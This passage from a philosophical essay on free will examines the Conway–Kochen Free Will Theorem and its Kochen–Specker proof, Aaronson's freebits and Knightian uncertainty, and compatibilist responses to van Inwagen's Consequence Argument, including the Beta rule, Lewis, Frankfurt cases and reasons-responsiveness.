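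3. By TWIN, if Ben's direction is one of Ann's three, they get the same result in that direction. Since they could have chosen any of their options, Ann's three results must be the ones that Ben would get in those directions.
4. By SPIN, one of Ann's results is 0 and the other two are 1.
5. So we can label each direction with the result Ben would get in it. Among any three perpendicular directions, exactly one has the label 0, and two perpendicular directions never both have the label 0.
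6. But there is a set of 33 directions that nobody can label in this way.

Kochen and Ernst Specker proved a version of step 6 in 1967 with 117 directions, and Asher Peres later found the set of 33. The proof with 33 directions is short enough to check by hand. Three coordinates specify a direction, so (1, 0, 0) points along the *x*-axis, and opposite directions count as the same. Two directions are perpendicular if the products of their matching coordinates add up to zero. Let *s* be the square root of 2. The 33 directions are those with coordinates (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, *s*, 0) or (1, 1, *s*), in any order and with any signs.

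| Directions | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | One of the three axes must have 0, and we can call it the *x*-axis |
| (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | 1 | They are the other two axes |
| (0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, −1) | 1 | Both are perpendicular to (1, 0, 0) |
| (*s*, −1, 1) and (*s*, 1, 1) | 0 | (0, 1, 1) is perpendicular to (*s*, −1, 1) and (*s*, 1, −1), so one of these has 0. (0, 1, −1) is perpendicular to (*s*, 1, 1) and (*s*, −1, −1), so one of these has 0. Any other choice leads to the same contradiction with the axes swapped or reversed |
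| (1, *s*, 0) and (1, −*s*, 0) | 1 | Each is perpendicular to one of the directions in the row above |
| (*s*, −1, 0) and (*s*, 1, 0) | 0 | Each is perpendicular to (0, 0, 1) and to one of the directions in the row above, which all have 1 |
| (1, *s*, 1), (1, *s*, −1), (1, −*s*, 1) and (1, −*s*, −1) | 1 | Each is perpendicular to one of the directions in the row above |
| (1, 0, −1) and (1, 0, 1) | 0 | The first is perpendicular to (1, *s*, 1) and (1, −*s*, 1), and the second to (1, *s*, −1) and (1, −*s*, −1) |

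The last two directions are perpendicular to each other and both have 0, which breaks the rule. So earlier events do not determine the results.

The argument against determinism still holds even though real measurements are never in exactly perpendicular directions. Conway and Kochen calculate that if the angles are accurate to within one degree, results that conflict with SPIN or TWIN should occur less than once in 800 experiments. If earlier events determined the results, such conflicts would have to occur at least once in every 40 experiments.

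Conway and Kochen call a choice or a result free if it is "not a function of" anything that has happened earlier. They conclude that if the experimenters' choices are free, the particles' results are free in the same sense. The definition does not mention reasons, purposes or control, so an atom that decays at an undetermined moment would also count as free. They say they meant the phrase "free will" to be provocative. According to Aaronson, when people point out that human free will is irrelevant to the theorem, Conway likes to suggest calling it the Free Whim Theorem.

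Conway and Kochen admit that they cannot prove that experimenters' choices are undetermined. History could be like the second showing of a film, in which everything is already settled, though a friend seeing it for the first time doesn't know what will happen. But they find it hard to take science seriously in such a world, since nature could prevent us from making the tests that would refute our theories.

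Kochen (2022), in *On the Free Will Theorem*, tries to do without free choices. Suppose a theory predicts a result for each direction in which Ben might measure. His computer goes through 40 sets of three perpendicular directions in a fixed order and stops at the first set whose predicted results are not two 1s and a 0. The Kochen–Specker result guarantees that such a set exists. The computer then measures the particle in those directions. By SPIN, the measured results are two 1s and a 0, so the prediction was wrong, although nobody made a choice.

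This refutes any theory that could supply the computer with such a list. But determinists can reply that the past settles which measurement Ben makes as well as its result, so it need not settle the results of measurements he never makes. Kochen derives the list by varying the directions while holding the rest of the past fixed, which the assumption of free choice had allowed. Determinists who reply this way have to accept that the particles' hidden properties match the experimenters' choices in just the right way every time. The physicist Gerard 't Hooft defends a view of this kind. Aaronson compares it to the creationist idea that God planted fossils to confuse palaeontologists.

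### Whether the results are a matter of chance

Conway and Kochen argue that even if the results are undetermined, they are not simply random. Suppose that a random number were generated whenever someone measured a particle. They argue that it would make no difference if all the numbers were generated in advance and the particles had access to them. The numbers would then be among the earlier events, so the results would be a function of earlier events, which the theorem excludes. They therefore think that adding randomness to a deterministic theory cannot explain how the particles behave.

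The physicist Roderich Tumulka objected that it can make a big difference when the random numbers are generated. In a theory he had developed, the chances of the results depend on what both experimenters choose to measure, so the right random numbers could not be generated in advance without knowing their choices. Conway and Kochen replied that a separate list of random numbers could be prepared for each of the 1,320 combinations of Ann's 40 options and Ben's 33. The results would then come from the list that matches Ann and Ben's choices.

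Goldstein, Tausk, Tumulka and colleagues point out the problem with this in *What Does the Free Will Theorem Actually Prove?* (2009). To pick the relevant list, nature would need information about both choices before producing either result. What happens on Earth would then depend on a choice made on Mars, which MIN forbids.

They also describe chances that satisfy all three assumptions. Suppose that Ben's direction is the first of Ann's three. The possible results then have these chances:

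| Ann's results | Ben's result | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

The chances are similar if Ben's direction is Ann's second or third. If it is none of the three, Ann still has a 1/3 chance of each set of results, and Ben independently has a 1/3 chance of getting 0. SPIN holds because Ann always gets two 1s and a 0, and TWIN holds because the results agree whenever the directions do. MIN holds in the sense that neither person's chances depend on what the other chooses, although the chances of pairs of results depend on both choices. The probabilities quantum mechanics gives for the experiment also have these features.

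This is why the time of the throw matters. While the results are still open, Ann's chances can be the same whatever Ben chooses. The proof of the theorem shows that if the dice had already been thrown for every combination of choices, at least one person's result would have to depend on the other's choice.

Kochen suggested to Tumulka that MIN should require Ann's actual result, not just its chances, to be independent of Ben's choice. Goldstein and colleagues answer that they don't see what this would mean in a theory in which only chances exist beforehand. They add that the theorem's conclusion about deterministic theories was not new, since it follows from work John Bell published in 1964, and several people had derived it from the same experiment in the 1980s.

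Conway and Kochen themselves describe a way for chance to produce the results. To show that their assumptions are consistent, they imagine an agent called Janus, who picks one observer's view of which measurement comes first. He decides the first result with "a truly random coin, or his own free will", and then fills in whatever SPIN and TWIN require. They do not accept this as an explanation, because a Janus who had picked a different observer would explain the results equally well. Even so, no one could tell from the results whether Janus had used the coin or his free will.

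So the theorem is not a counterexample to step 3. If its assumptions are true, neither laws nor earlier random events settled the results, but each result can still have an objective chance until the measurement. Aaronson says a more accurate name would be the "freshly-generated randomness theorem", and that Ann and Ben could be machines that throw dice to choose their directions. Since the proof doesn't use probabilities, it doesn't exclude lawless results either. But quantum mechanics gives each of Ann's possible sets of results a chance of 1/3, so we have no reason to think they are lawless.

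### Correlation without control

Conway and Kochen thought they could distinguish freedom from randomness because "free behavior can be twinned, while random behavior cannot". Kochen answers the dilemma with a similar idea. He agrees that tossing a coin to decide what to do would not give anyone free will. But he claims that the particles' results are not merely random, because they are correlated, and that these correlations allow for human free will.

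The chances in the table above are correlated, but they are still chances. Suppose Alice has a twin sister, and their brother asks each of them in separate rooms whether the car is all right. Each sister is equally likely to lie or tell the truth, but their answers always agree. If Alice's answer is not up to her when it is like a coin toss, it does not become up to her because her sister's answer always matches it.

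Kochen speculates that if the brain is a network of quantum components, such correlations could produce a spontaneity that leads to our free will. Aaronson doubts that the brain works like this, because the fragile quantum states that produce the correlations would be very unlikely to last in anything so hot and wet. Conway and Kochen had earlier suggested that most of the particles' decisions cancel out, but that our brains prevent some of this and combine what remains into free will. They say we cannot at present understand how the free decisions of particles and humans are connected. Even if the brain does combine many undetermined events, we would still need to know why the result is up to the person and not just a larger undetermined event.

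Nayakar and Srikanth (2010), in *Quantum randomness and free will*, object that particles have freedom without control, which is "simply pure randomness". On their account, an act is free only if the physical past does not completely determine it and it depends on something in the agent's mind. A particle can meet the first condition but not the second, because it has no mind.

Nayakar and Srikanth propose that a human mind can change the probabilities of certain quantum events in the brain. If Alice would otherwise have a 0.7 chance of lying and a 0.3 chance of telling the truth, her mind could bring about either answer, but not one that had no chance of happening. Over many decisions, the outcomes in people's brains would depart from the probabilities that quantum mechanics gives, which is what Pereboom says we should expect if agents settle what they do. Nayakar and Srikanth think these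 departures would be hard to observe because of other noise in the brain.

This proposal is about control, but it assumes that the mind has it and does not explain how. They recognise that this leads to a regress like the one in Strawson's Basic Argument, because an undetermined intention looks random unless something further in Alice's mind settles it.

### Uncertainty without a probability

Aaronson rejects the dilemma but accepts more of it than most people who reject it, because he agrees that an event with a definite objective chance is no more free than a determined one. His example is a robot that makes some of its decisions by counting the decays of radioactive atoms. If we replaced the atoms with a computer program that imitates them, nobody would think we had taken away the robot's free will. So if the robot has no free will with the program, he thinks, it had none with the atoms.

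But he finds a gap in the usual claim that undetermined events are "arbitrary, capricious, and random". An event can be arbitrary, in the sense that nothing earlier determined it, without coming from a process with knowable probabilities. Suppose a computer program fails only when its random number generator produces 3456. The programmer can calculate how often this will happen and may decide to ignore it. If the program fails only when the *user* types 3456, the programmer can't calculate how often that will happen, because 3456 may be the number the user cares about.

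This is Knightian uncertainty, which can be represented by a set of probability distributions instead of one. In Aaronson's example, a lender thinks a homeowner will default on a mortgage with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, but will not give a more precise estimate.

This is different from thinking that the probability is 0.2. Suppose 1,000 such homeowners decide independently. Someone who puts each one's probability of defaulting at 0.2 should expect about 200 defaults and be almost certain that there will be between 160 and 240. The lender can say only that there will probably be between about 100 and 300.

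The lender may also refuse both sides of a bet. For example, a ticket might pay £1 if a particular homeowner defaults. If the probability of default is at least 0.1, the lender can safely buy the ticket for 10p, and if it is at most 0.3, the lender can safely sell it for 30p. At 20p, the lender may refuse to do either. People who think all uncertainty should be expressed as probabilities call this irrational, because they assume a rational person should always be willing to take at least one side of a bet. Aaronson and others doubt that assumption. He adds that even if every rational person has probabilities, two rational people can start with different ones, so it does not follow that there is an objective probability for them to discover.

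He says that the people who call free will incoherent would be right if all uncertainty were probabilistic. He proposes that some uncertainty about human decisions may be Knightian, because no possible predictor could find the right probabilities without destroying the person.

### Freebits

According to Aaronson, such uncertainty can exist even if the laws of physics give precise probabilities, because the laws only tell us what follows from a starting point. If we know the state of a quantum system, we can calculate the probability of each result of any measurement on it, but if we don't, we may have no way to assign probabilities to its possible states.

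The simplest quantum system is a qubit, and one example is the polarisation of a photon. Leaving aside some details, we can write its state as

α|0⟩ + β|1⟩

where |0⟩ and |1⟩ are the states that always give the results 0 and 1, and α² and β² are the probabilities of getting 0 and 1 when we measure it. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.8, these are 0.36 and 0.64. A measurement gives only one of the two results, and it destroys the rest of the information about α and β. We could work out their values if we could make many copies of the qubit and measure them all. But according to the no-cloning theorem, no physical process can copy an unknown quantum state.

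The proof uses the fact that quantum processes are linear. If we know what a process does to |0⟩ and to |1⟩, then what it does to a combination of them is the same combination of the outcomes. Suppose that a machine turned |0⟩ into two copies, |00⟩, and |1⟩ into |11⟩. It would then have to turn our qubit into

α|00⟩ + β|11⟩

but two real copies of the qubit would be in the state

α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩.

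These are the same only if α or β is zero. With the values above, measuring the machine's two qubits would always give matching results, whereas two real copies would give different results 46 per cent of the time.

Aaronson defines a freebit as a qubit whose state is subject to Knightian uncertainty even in the most complete physical description possible. For example, its probability of giving 1 might lie between 0.1 and 0.3, with no possible measurement that would narrow the range. An ordinary bit could not serve as a freebit, because a predictor could read it without changing it.

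Most unknown qubits are not freebits either. If photons from a laser have an odd polarisation, a predictor could examine the laser beforehand and calculate the probabilities. The same goes for a qubit that came from any object large enough to examine without disturbing it. So a freebit's history must go back to the beginning of the universe without passing through such an object.

Aaronson's best candidates are photons of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation that fills space, many of which have travelled undisturbed since about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. He admits that these photons can't be enough on their own. A freebit's history would also have to extend back through those first 380,000 years, and it would be strange if people lost their freedom by going down a deep mine that shielded them from the radiation.

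A freebit could affect a decision if the brain magnified its effects. A photon might slightly disturb the molecules near a channel in the wall of a nerve cell, causing the channel to open and the cell to fire. That cell would then make other cells fire. If this happened to Alice as she was deciding what to tell her brother, nobody could have predicted her answer or calculated its probability.

### A lie with a chance that nobody could know

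Alice's lie would still not be a lawless event. Aaronson accepts that the state of the universe at the Big Bang, if anyone knew it, would settle everything afterwards except the chance outcomes of quantum measurements. That state includes the states of all the freebits. So given the complete state of the world and the laws, the lie would have had an objective chance, such as 0.3, that nobody could ever discover. Step 3 would then be true of the lie, because that step is about what the world leaves open, not what anyone can know.

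Aaronson replies that the complete state of the early universe is not simply a fact about the past that we have to accept. He distinguishes large-scale facts, which someone could have discovered without disturbing anything, from small-scale ones, such as the polarisation of an undisturbed photon. Nothing we do can affect whether a dinosaur kicked a certain rock. But many small-scale pasts are compatible with the same large-scale history, and our choices might help to select among them. He therefore rejects the premise of van Inwagen's Consequence Argument that nothing about the remote past is up to us.

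This depends on what the philosopher Carl Hoefer calls freedom "from the inside out". The basic equations of physics work equally well forwards and backwards in time. They connect the state of a photon last year with Alice's lie today, but do not imply that either explains the other. Hoefer argues that we may therefore treat our own decisions as explaining the photon's state.

To avoid paradoxes, Aaronson allows causes to work backwards in time only on small-scale facts. A small-scale fact with a later cause cannot cause anything else, so nobody could use such a cause to change a record, send a message to the past or prevent their own birth.

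If Alice's lie explains the state of the photon, then the photon does not explain her lie, and the past is less of a threat to her freedom. But Aaronson says that when a small-scale fact and a later event fix each other, he treats the later event as the cause "purely by convention." A convention cannot make it true that the lie is up to Alice. It could at most remove one reason for thinking that it isn't.

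### Prediction machines and the brain

Aaronson distinguishes strong compatibilism from weak compatibilism. Strong compatibilism is the view that a person, Alice, could have free will even if there were actually a machine that predicted all her future choices. Where exact prediction was impossible, the machine would give accurate probabilities, as physicists can for a radioactive atom. Alice could check the predictions afterwards, perhaps by opening a sealed envelope. Weak compatibilism is the view that she could have free will in a world governed by mechanical laws, but not necessarily in one where someone could build the machine.

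Aaronson accepts the weak view and rejects the strong one. He uses "compatibilism" more broadly than most philosophers, since his mechanical laws may involve chance. Most compatibilists would not mind the machine. If it predicted Alice's lie from her fear of her brother's temper, they could say this shows that she acted from her own fear. But Aaronson finds it hard to see why we would still ascribe free will to someone whose workings we understood completely. He also worries that a perfect predictor would be a second copy of the person, making it unclear which was the original.

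Existing experiments do not come close to such a machine. Researchers who used brain scans to predict which of two buttons a person would press were right about 60 per cent of the time. Aaronson wrote a simple program that asked people to type G and H in any order and guessed the next letter from the pattern so far. Without brain scans, it was right about 70 per cent of the time.

He treats his proposal as a hypothesis that evidence could refute, and does not claim that it is true. It would fail in any of these cases:

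- Scientists learn to predict people as accurately as comets, or to give equally accurate probabilities for everything they do.
- The brain stores everything relevant to thought and memory on a scale large enough for a machine to read without disturbing it, and smaller events add only noise with known probabilities.
- Quantum events take too long to affect what a person does. Aaronson thinks that a delay of ten seconds would be acceptable, but a year would not.
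- Any quantum event that affects a decision also leaves other traces, which a predictor could measure instead.
- Every quantum state that affects the brain comes from some larger object that a predictor could have examined.
- Physicists find a simple and complete description of the early universe.

When Aaronson wrote, neuroscientists did not know whether the apparent randomness in nerve cells came from quantum events or only from unknown details of ordinary molecular motion. Haim Sompolinsky, one of the neuroscientists he quotes, thought that existing knowledge did not rule out an undetermined brain, but doubted that tiny fluctuations had any role in thought.

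### The gerbil in the box

The weather is also hard to predict, but nobody thinks it has free will. Aaronson replies that the uncertainty about the weather is probably not Knightian. Suppose a computer has calculated a 23 per cent chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on a certain day next year. Adding one butterfly to the calculation might change whether the storm happens, but it would hardly change the probability, because that is already an average over many possible histories. A brain may be different because a nerve cell fires only when the signals reaching it pass a threshold. A tiny change to a cell close to its threshold could greatly change the probability of what the person does.

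If this is right, freebits could make brains unpredictable in a way that the weather is not. But this does not show that they give anyone control, and the objection Aaronson considers most serious suggests that they do not. Imagine a computer running a deterministic program that is intelligent enough to pass for a human in conversation. When two options are roughly equal, the program uses the movements of a gerbil in a box to choose between them. If those movements are subject to Knightian uncertainty, the computer and the gerbil together are both intelligent and unpredictable, which is what Aaronson seems to want for human freedom. Without the gerbil, the program is predictable. But it is absurd to think that a gerbil with no idea what is going on could give the program its freedom.

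Aaronson answers that we can disconnect the gerbil, or replace it with another gerbil or a random number generator, without changing the program, so the gerbil is just part of the program's surroundings. In a brain, there may be no way to separate the unpredictable part from the part that thinks. Recording all the details relevant to thought might require measuring some so small that the measurement would change them.

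This does not answer the objection, though it may be a good reason to think that nobody could copy a brain. If the gerbil's movements were so mixed up with the program that removing them would ruin it, we could no longer predict the program or copy it perfectly, but the gerbil would still be running around for no reason connected with the program's decisions. In the same way, if a freebit tips the balance between Alice's fear and her honesty, which way it tips is not her doing, even if the freebit is an inseparable part of her brain.

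We can also compare two worlds in which Alice has the same fears and values and thinks about her answer in the same way. In the first, a machine could discover that her chance of lying is 0.3, while in the second, no machine could discover any chance. If the lie is not up to her in the first world, it is hard to see how the lack of such a machine would make it up to her in the second. Freebits would prevent any predictor from knowing her answer before she gave it, but they would not help her choose it.

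Aaronson does not say that they would. He writes that "free will can't be identified with unpredictability", and calls what he is investigating "Knightian freedom". He thinks that unpredictability is necessary for free will but not sufficient, and that we can make progress on the empirical question of whether people are predictable even if we cannot settle the philosophical one. In his view, free will combines the idea that nothing outside you constrains your choices with the idea that you will them yourself. He leaves out the second idea because, whatever we observed, a sceptic could always say that God or the universe had really made the decision. But step 4 is about that second idea, since Alice's lie can be up to her only if she is the one who decides to tell it.

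## Free will as acting from one's own reasons: the compatibilist reply

Compatibilists think that Alice can be the one who decides to lie even if the state of the world before her birth made her decision inevitable. They don't need a third kind of event, because they deny the part of step 4 about the past, which van Inwagen's Consequence Argument defends.

Van Inwagen's argument, which he first thought of in 1965, also applies to Alice's lie about the car. Suppose determinism is true and Alice lies but is able to tell the truth. Then she is able to bring about a future in which she tells it. That future must either begin with a break from the actual past, have a different past all the way back to the Big Bang, or have different laws of nature. Van Inwagen thinks it obvious that she can't bring about any of these.

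He had great trouble publishing the argument because journal referees thought its conclusion was plainly false. Donald Davidson wrote in 1973 that Hume, Schlick, Ayer and others had already done all that should ever have been needed to remove the confusions that make determinism seem incompatible with freedom.

### The Consequence Argument

Van Inwagen gave the argument its best-known form in 1983, and Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, sets it out step by step. Let N(*p*) mean that *p* is true and that nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether it is true. There are two rules:

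- **Alpha.** If *p* is necessarily true, then N(*p*).
- **Beta.** If N(*p*), and N(if *p* then *q*), then N(*q*).

Beta is the transfer principle. For example, if nobody has a choice about whether a volcano erupts, and nobody has a choice about whether the island is buried if it does, then nobody has a choice about whether the island is buried. Here "if *p* then *q*" means only that it is not the case that *p* is true and *q* is false.

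Let *P* be a complete description of the world long before there were people, *L* a statement of all the laws of nature, and *A* the statement that Alice lies.

1. Necessarily, if *P* and *L*, then *A*. (This follows from determinism.)
2. So necessarily, if *P*, then if *L* then *A*.
3. So N(if *P*, then if *L* then *A*). (Alpha)
4. N(*P*), since nobody has a choice about the remote past.
5. So N(if *L* then *A*). (Beta)
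6. N(*L*), since nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.
7. So N(*A*): nobody, including Alice, has a choice about whether she lies. (Beta)

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that Beta is invalid. Necessarily, if *p*, then if *q*, then both *p* and *q*. By Alpha, nobody has a choice about that, so two uses of Beta take us from N(*p*) and N(*q*) to N(*p* and *q*). But suppose that nobody tosses a certain fair coin, although somebody could have. The coin does not land heads, and nobody had a choice about that, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads. For the same reason, nobody had a choice about its not landing tails. Yet somebody did have a choice about its landing neither heads nor tails, since tossing it would have made it land one way or the other.

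Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample. He has since proposed several new versions of the argument, and admits he is less confident of the revised Beta than he once was of the original. One of his repairs changes N to mean "untouchable". A truth is untouchable if nobody has ever been able to do anything such that, if they had done it, the truth might have been false. The truth that the coin did not land heads is not untouchable, because somebody could have tossed the coin, and it might then have landed heads. The counterexample therefore fails, and Hausmann argues that on this reading Beta follows from the standard logic of statements about what would have happened.

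The other repair leaves the meaning of N alone and changes the rule. Alicia Finch and Ted Warfield (1998), in *The Mind Argument and Libertarianism*, use a principle that Turner states as follows: if N(*p*), and *p* necessitates *q*, then N(*q*). This doesn't allow anyone to combine two truths into one, so the coin is no threat to it. The argument becomes:

1. N(*P* and *L*).
2. Necessarily, if *P* and *L*, then *A*.
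3. So N(*A*).

The argument's first premise now has to cover the past and the laws together, because we can no longer derive it from N(*P*) and N(*L*). Most people who accept that nobody has a choice about either will accept the combined premise too. There seems to be no act that would give someone a choice about the combination of the past and the laws, as tossing the coin does in the coin example.

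### The same rule applied to chance

The repair also matters for the other half of the dilemma, because the original Beta supported the Mind Argument against free will in an undetermined world. The argument is named after the journal *Mind*, where R. E. Hobart and others published versions of it. Let *R* be the statement that Alice has certain fears and values when her brother rings, and suppose that these cause her to lie without determining that she will.

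1. N(*R*). Nobody has a choice, when the telephone rings, about what she already fears and values.
2. N(if *R* then *A*). Whether those fears and values lead to a lie is a matter of chance, and nobody has a choice about that.
3. So N(*A*). (Beta)

An opponent of free will could thus use the original Beta rule to defend both parts of step 4. This put libertarians in an awkward position, because they relied on the rule to reject compatibilism but had to resist it here.

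Finch and Warfield point out that their rule removes the awkwardness. Reaching step 3 with it requires the premise that *R* necessitates *A*, which is false because her lie was undetermined. So a libertarian can consistently accept the repaired Consequence Argument and reject the Mind Argument.

Van Inwagen's repair keeps the form of Beta, so the Mind Argument remains valid, but its second premise becomes doubtful. Alice could have paused a second longer before answering. Her fears and values would have been the same, but she might have told the truth, since they did not determine her answer. So the truth that she lied if she had those fears and values is not untouchable. This does little to help libertarians, though, because a truth can fail to be untouchable and still not be up to anyone. Someone who can toss a coin can make it possible for the coin to land heads without controlling how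 it lands.

Critics of libertarianism have since looked for arguments that don't rely on the old rule. Shabo's comparison of choices to the Randomizer is one, and Finch (2012) offers another in *Against Libertarianism*. She argues that if people act freely and the Consequence Argument is sound, then nothing in the laws of nature can ground their acting freely, which leads to a vicious regress. Botting (2014), in *Consequence Arguments*, argues that arguments parallel to van Inwagen's would show that libertarian free will is also incompatible with indeterminism. So the claim that chance removes control may still be true, but it needs its own defence.

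### What would have been different

Most of the examples that make transfer plausible are like the volcano. Kokko (2025), in *The Paradox of Freedom*, objects that nobody in van Inwagen's examples is making a choice, so naturally nobody has a choice about what happens. The question is whether the principle also holds when the chain of events runs through someone's deliberation, as it does when Alice considers what to say. McKenna, in *A timid response to the consequence argument*, likewise finds no good examples for the principle that don't already assume what incompatibilists want to prove.

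Many compatibilists focus instead on what it means to have a choice about the past and the laws. Suppose Alice lied in a deterministic world. If she had told the truth, the past or the laws would have been different, but it doesn't follow that she would have changed them. Similarly, if a barometer had given a different reading this morning, the air pressure would have been different beforehand, but the barometer would not have changed the pressure. In *The counterfactual structure of the consequence argument*, Rummens describes the ability to do otherwise as one that Alice would have used in a world whose past or laws had been different all along.

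In 1981, David Lewis drew a related distinction between two senses of being able to break a law of nature. In the strong sense, it means being able to do something that is itself a breach of the law or causes one, which nobody can do. In the weak sense, it means being able to do something such that, if we had done it, a law would have been broken. Lewis thought that we all have this weak ability in a deterministic world, because if Alice had told the truth, some tiny event in her brain would first have departed from the actual laws.

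Compatibilists can use this distinction against the repaired argument. If having a choice about something means being able to cause it to be otherwise, then nobody has a choice about the past and the laws. But it does not follow that Alice has no choice about lying, because she might be able to cause her answer to be different without being able to cause the past to be different. If having a choice instead means being able to do something such that, if one had done it, the thing would have been otherwise, then the rule is valid. But a compatibilist can say that Alice has a choice about the past and the laws in this weak and harmless sense.

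Incompatibilists think this misses what matters about having a choice, which is whether Alice could have told the truth given everything that had already happened. Van Inwagen (2025), in *Ginet's Principle*, defends Carl Ginet's idea that our freedom is "the freedom to add to the given past". If that is right and the laws are also fixed, determinism rules out alternatives without any need for the transfer principle. But compatibilists reject Ginet's idea. Rummens concludes that the debate has reached a stalemate between two ideas of what being able to do otherwise means.

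Nelson, in *Breakin' the Law*, thinks that Lewis refuted the Consequence Argument but did not address the underlying worry. A man up to his neck in quicksand may still have the ability to turn a cartwheel, but he lacks the opportunity. Building on work by Kadri Vihvelin, Nelson suggests that we have an opportunity to act differently only if, had we done so, everything outside our causal control might still have been just as it is. On this view, nobody in a deterministic world ever has the opportunity to do otherwise, because the past or the laws would have had to be different.

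But the quicksand would stop the man however hard he tried, whereas Alice would have told the truth if she had tried. Determinism only implies that she wasn't going to try. Compatibilists and their opponents again disagree about whether this deprives her of an opportunity in the sense that matters for blame.

Nelson, who is not an incompatibilist, would deny that acting freely requires being able to do otherwise. The best-known argument against this requirement is Harry Frankfurt's, from 1969. Suppose a scientist has secretly put a device in Alice's head that will make her lie if she shows any sign of being about to tell the truth. She lies for her own reasons, and the device does nothing. She could not have told the truth, yet she seems just as much to blame as she would be without the device. Libertarians reply that if her choice is undetermined until she makes it, no device can detect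 in time whether it needs to intervene. Van Inwagen still holds, in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (2025), that people are responsible only if they were able to act otherwise on some occasion.

### From Hume to reasons-responsiveness

Compatibilists also need to say what freedom is. In the *Enquiry*, Hume defined liberty as "a power of acting or not acting, according to the determinations of the will". Alice has this liberty if she can speak or stay silent as she chooses. Hume thought everyone has it except prisoners in chains. He also argued that blame depends on causes, because a bad act that did not come from anything lasting in a person's character would be no reason to think worse of them.

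Hobart (a pen name of the American philosopher Dickinson Miller) went further in his 1934 paper, "Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It". He thought that calling an act mine means that it comes from me, with the character and wishes I have. To the extent that an act of will is undetermined, he argued, it is as if a man's legs suddenly carried him off somewhere he did not want to go. He claimed that in so far as people have free will, their acts must be determined by what they are like, but he did not claim that determinism is true.

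Ayer argued in 1954 that people fear determinism because they confuse causes with compulsion. He contrasted free acts with constrained ones, and held that not every cause is a constraint. An ordinary thief would not have stolen if he had decided against it, whereas a kleptomaniac may steal even if he decides not to. Both acts have causes, but only the kleptomaniac's causes bypass his decision. On this view, Alice lied freely if she would have told the truth had she chosen to, she was not acting from a compulsion, and nobody forced her.

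The difficulty is in the words "had she chosen to". Keith Lehrer described a person who is offered a bowl of red sweets but has such a horror of them that she cannot bring herself to choose one. She would take one if she chose to, but she is not able to take one. So we need to look at how the person comes to choose, as well as whether the act follows the choice.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza did this in 1998 using the idea of responsiveness to reasons. We ask what Alice would have done if she had decided in the same sort of way but the reasons had been different. Suppose her brother had said he was about to drive his children to school and needed to know whether the door still closed properly. If Alice would then have told the truth, her lie came from a way of deciding that takes account of reasons. If she would have lied even then, because she lies to her brother about everything,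 her lie did not come from such a way of deciding.

Fischer and Ravizza hold that she must recognise reasons, including moral ones, in an intelligible pattern and be capable of acting on at least some of them. It would be too strict to require that she would tell the truth whenever she had sufficient reason to. She arguably had sufficient reason already and lied out of fear, and the test would excuse everyone who knowingly does wrong. It would be too weak to require only a single case in which she would respond to a reason to tell the truth. Someone who would tell the truth for a payment of exactly £1,000 but not to save a life would pass that test, yet we would doubt that this person understood reasons at all.

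By this test, a deterministic world can contain both free and unfree acts. Kokko argues that most kinds of determinism conflict with freedom because they tie what a person does to only part of the situation. If Alice's upbringing made her lie whenever her brother sounded annoyed, whatever else was at stake, she would not be free in this respect. She could be free if what she did depended on everything that mattered to her about the case. Kokko suspects that people who fear determinism are often thinking of the first, rigid kind.

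The test can also count easy choices as free, though van Inwagen does not. If freedom is responsiveness to reasons, someone who sees every reason to do one thing and none to do another may be choosing as freely as anyone can. Martin Luther may really have been unable to recant when he said that he could do no other, and few people would think less of him for that.

### Alternatives at the level of persons

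List wants to keep the idea that people have alternatives, and thinks they can have them at the level of agents even if physics is deterministic. In *What's Wrong with the Consequence Argument*, he argues that van Inwagen confuses this level with that of fundamental physics. Two arrangements of particles might both fit Alice's fears, values and beliefs when the telephone rings, even though strict physical laws lead from one to the lie and from the other to the truth.

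An incompatibilist will answer that only one of the arrangements was in Alice's head. The particles settle whether she lies, even if we describe the lie in terms of persons, and the repaired rule requires only that. List could say that having a choice is a person-level idea that makes no sense when applied to particles. But it seems to make sense to say that nobody has a choice about whether a certain atom decays.

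Kokko raises a different problem. If the openness at the level of persons is real, two people with exactly the same fears, values and thoughts may give different answers, and nothing about them as persons explains why. The replays of Alice's choice were troubling for the same reason, and a deterministic explanation in terms of particles does not remove the problem.

List and Wlodek Rabinowicz answer this by distinguishing the options open to a person from those the person can endorse. They count a choice as free only if the person endorses it. Luther had other options, but he could endorse only the one he took. Kokko replies that their account still allows people to sometimes take an option they do not endorse, for no reason. List and Rabinowicz call such a choice unfree, but this does not help the person avoid it.

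Kokko keeps the distinction but gives up the claim that the final choice is open. A menu may offer a diner forty dishes, while the diner's tastes and appetite determine which one they order. Similarly, Alice's situation allows her to lie, confess or change the subject, and her reasons determine which she does. She needs these options to deliberate, but this does not mean that the whole process, including her reasons, could end in any of them.

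### How much determination freedom needs

Kokko agrees with Hobart that undetermined choices threaten control. On this view, we want "concrete control", meaning that our choices reliably follow from our own motives. If a choice between *A* and *B* is undetermined, a person may choose *A* even while knowing that *B* is much better. This risk remains even if the person caused the choice. Kokko adds that nobody has given a good reason for wanting a choice to be undetermined, apart from the conviction that free will requires it.

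The compatibilist reply concerns determination by a person's motives, not by physics. If atoms in Alice's brain decay at undetermined moments but this never affects what she decides, she still has complete control. But in a deterministic world, events in her brain that have nothing to do with her reasons might determine what she does.

We can therefore ask separately whether anything determines an agent's act and whether the act depends on the agent's reasons. Suppose several people often have to choose between telling the truth and lying. Their reasons sometimes favour the truth and sometimes a lie, as when a violent man asks where a friend is hiding.

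| Agent | Chance of telling the truth when reasons favour it | Chance of telling the truth when reasons favour a lie | Does the act depend on reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the best reasons | 100% | 0% | Completely |
| Follows the best reasons 95% of the time | 95% | 5% | Reliably |
| Tells the truth from habit | 95% | 95% | No |
| Decides by tossing a coin | 50% | 50% | No |
| Lies compulsively | 0% | 0% | No |

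A compulsive liar is as predictable as an agent who always follows the best reasons, and both may live in a deterministic world. But the liar lacks the kind of freedom that interests compatibilists, while an agent who follows reasons only 95 per cent of the time has a good deal of it. So full determination is not sufficient for responsiveness to reasons, and it doesn't seem necessary either.

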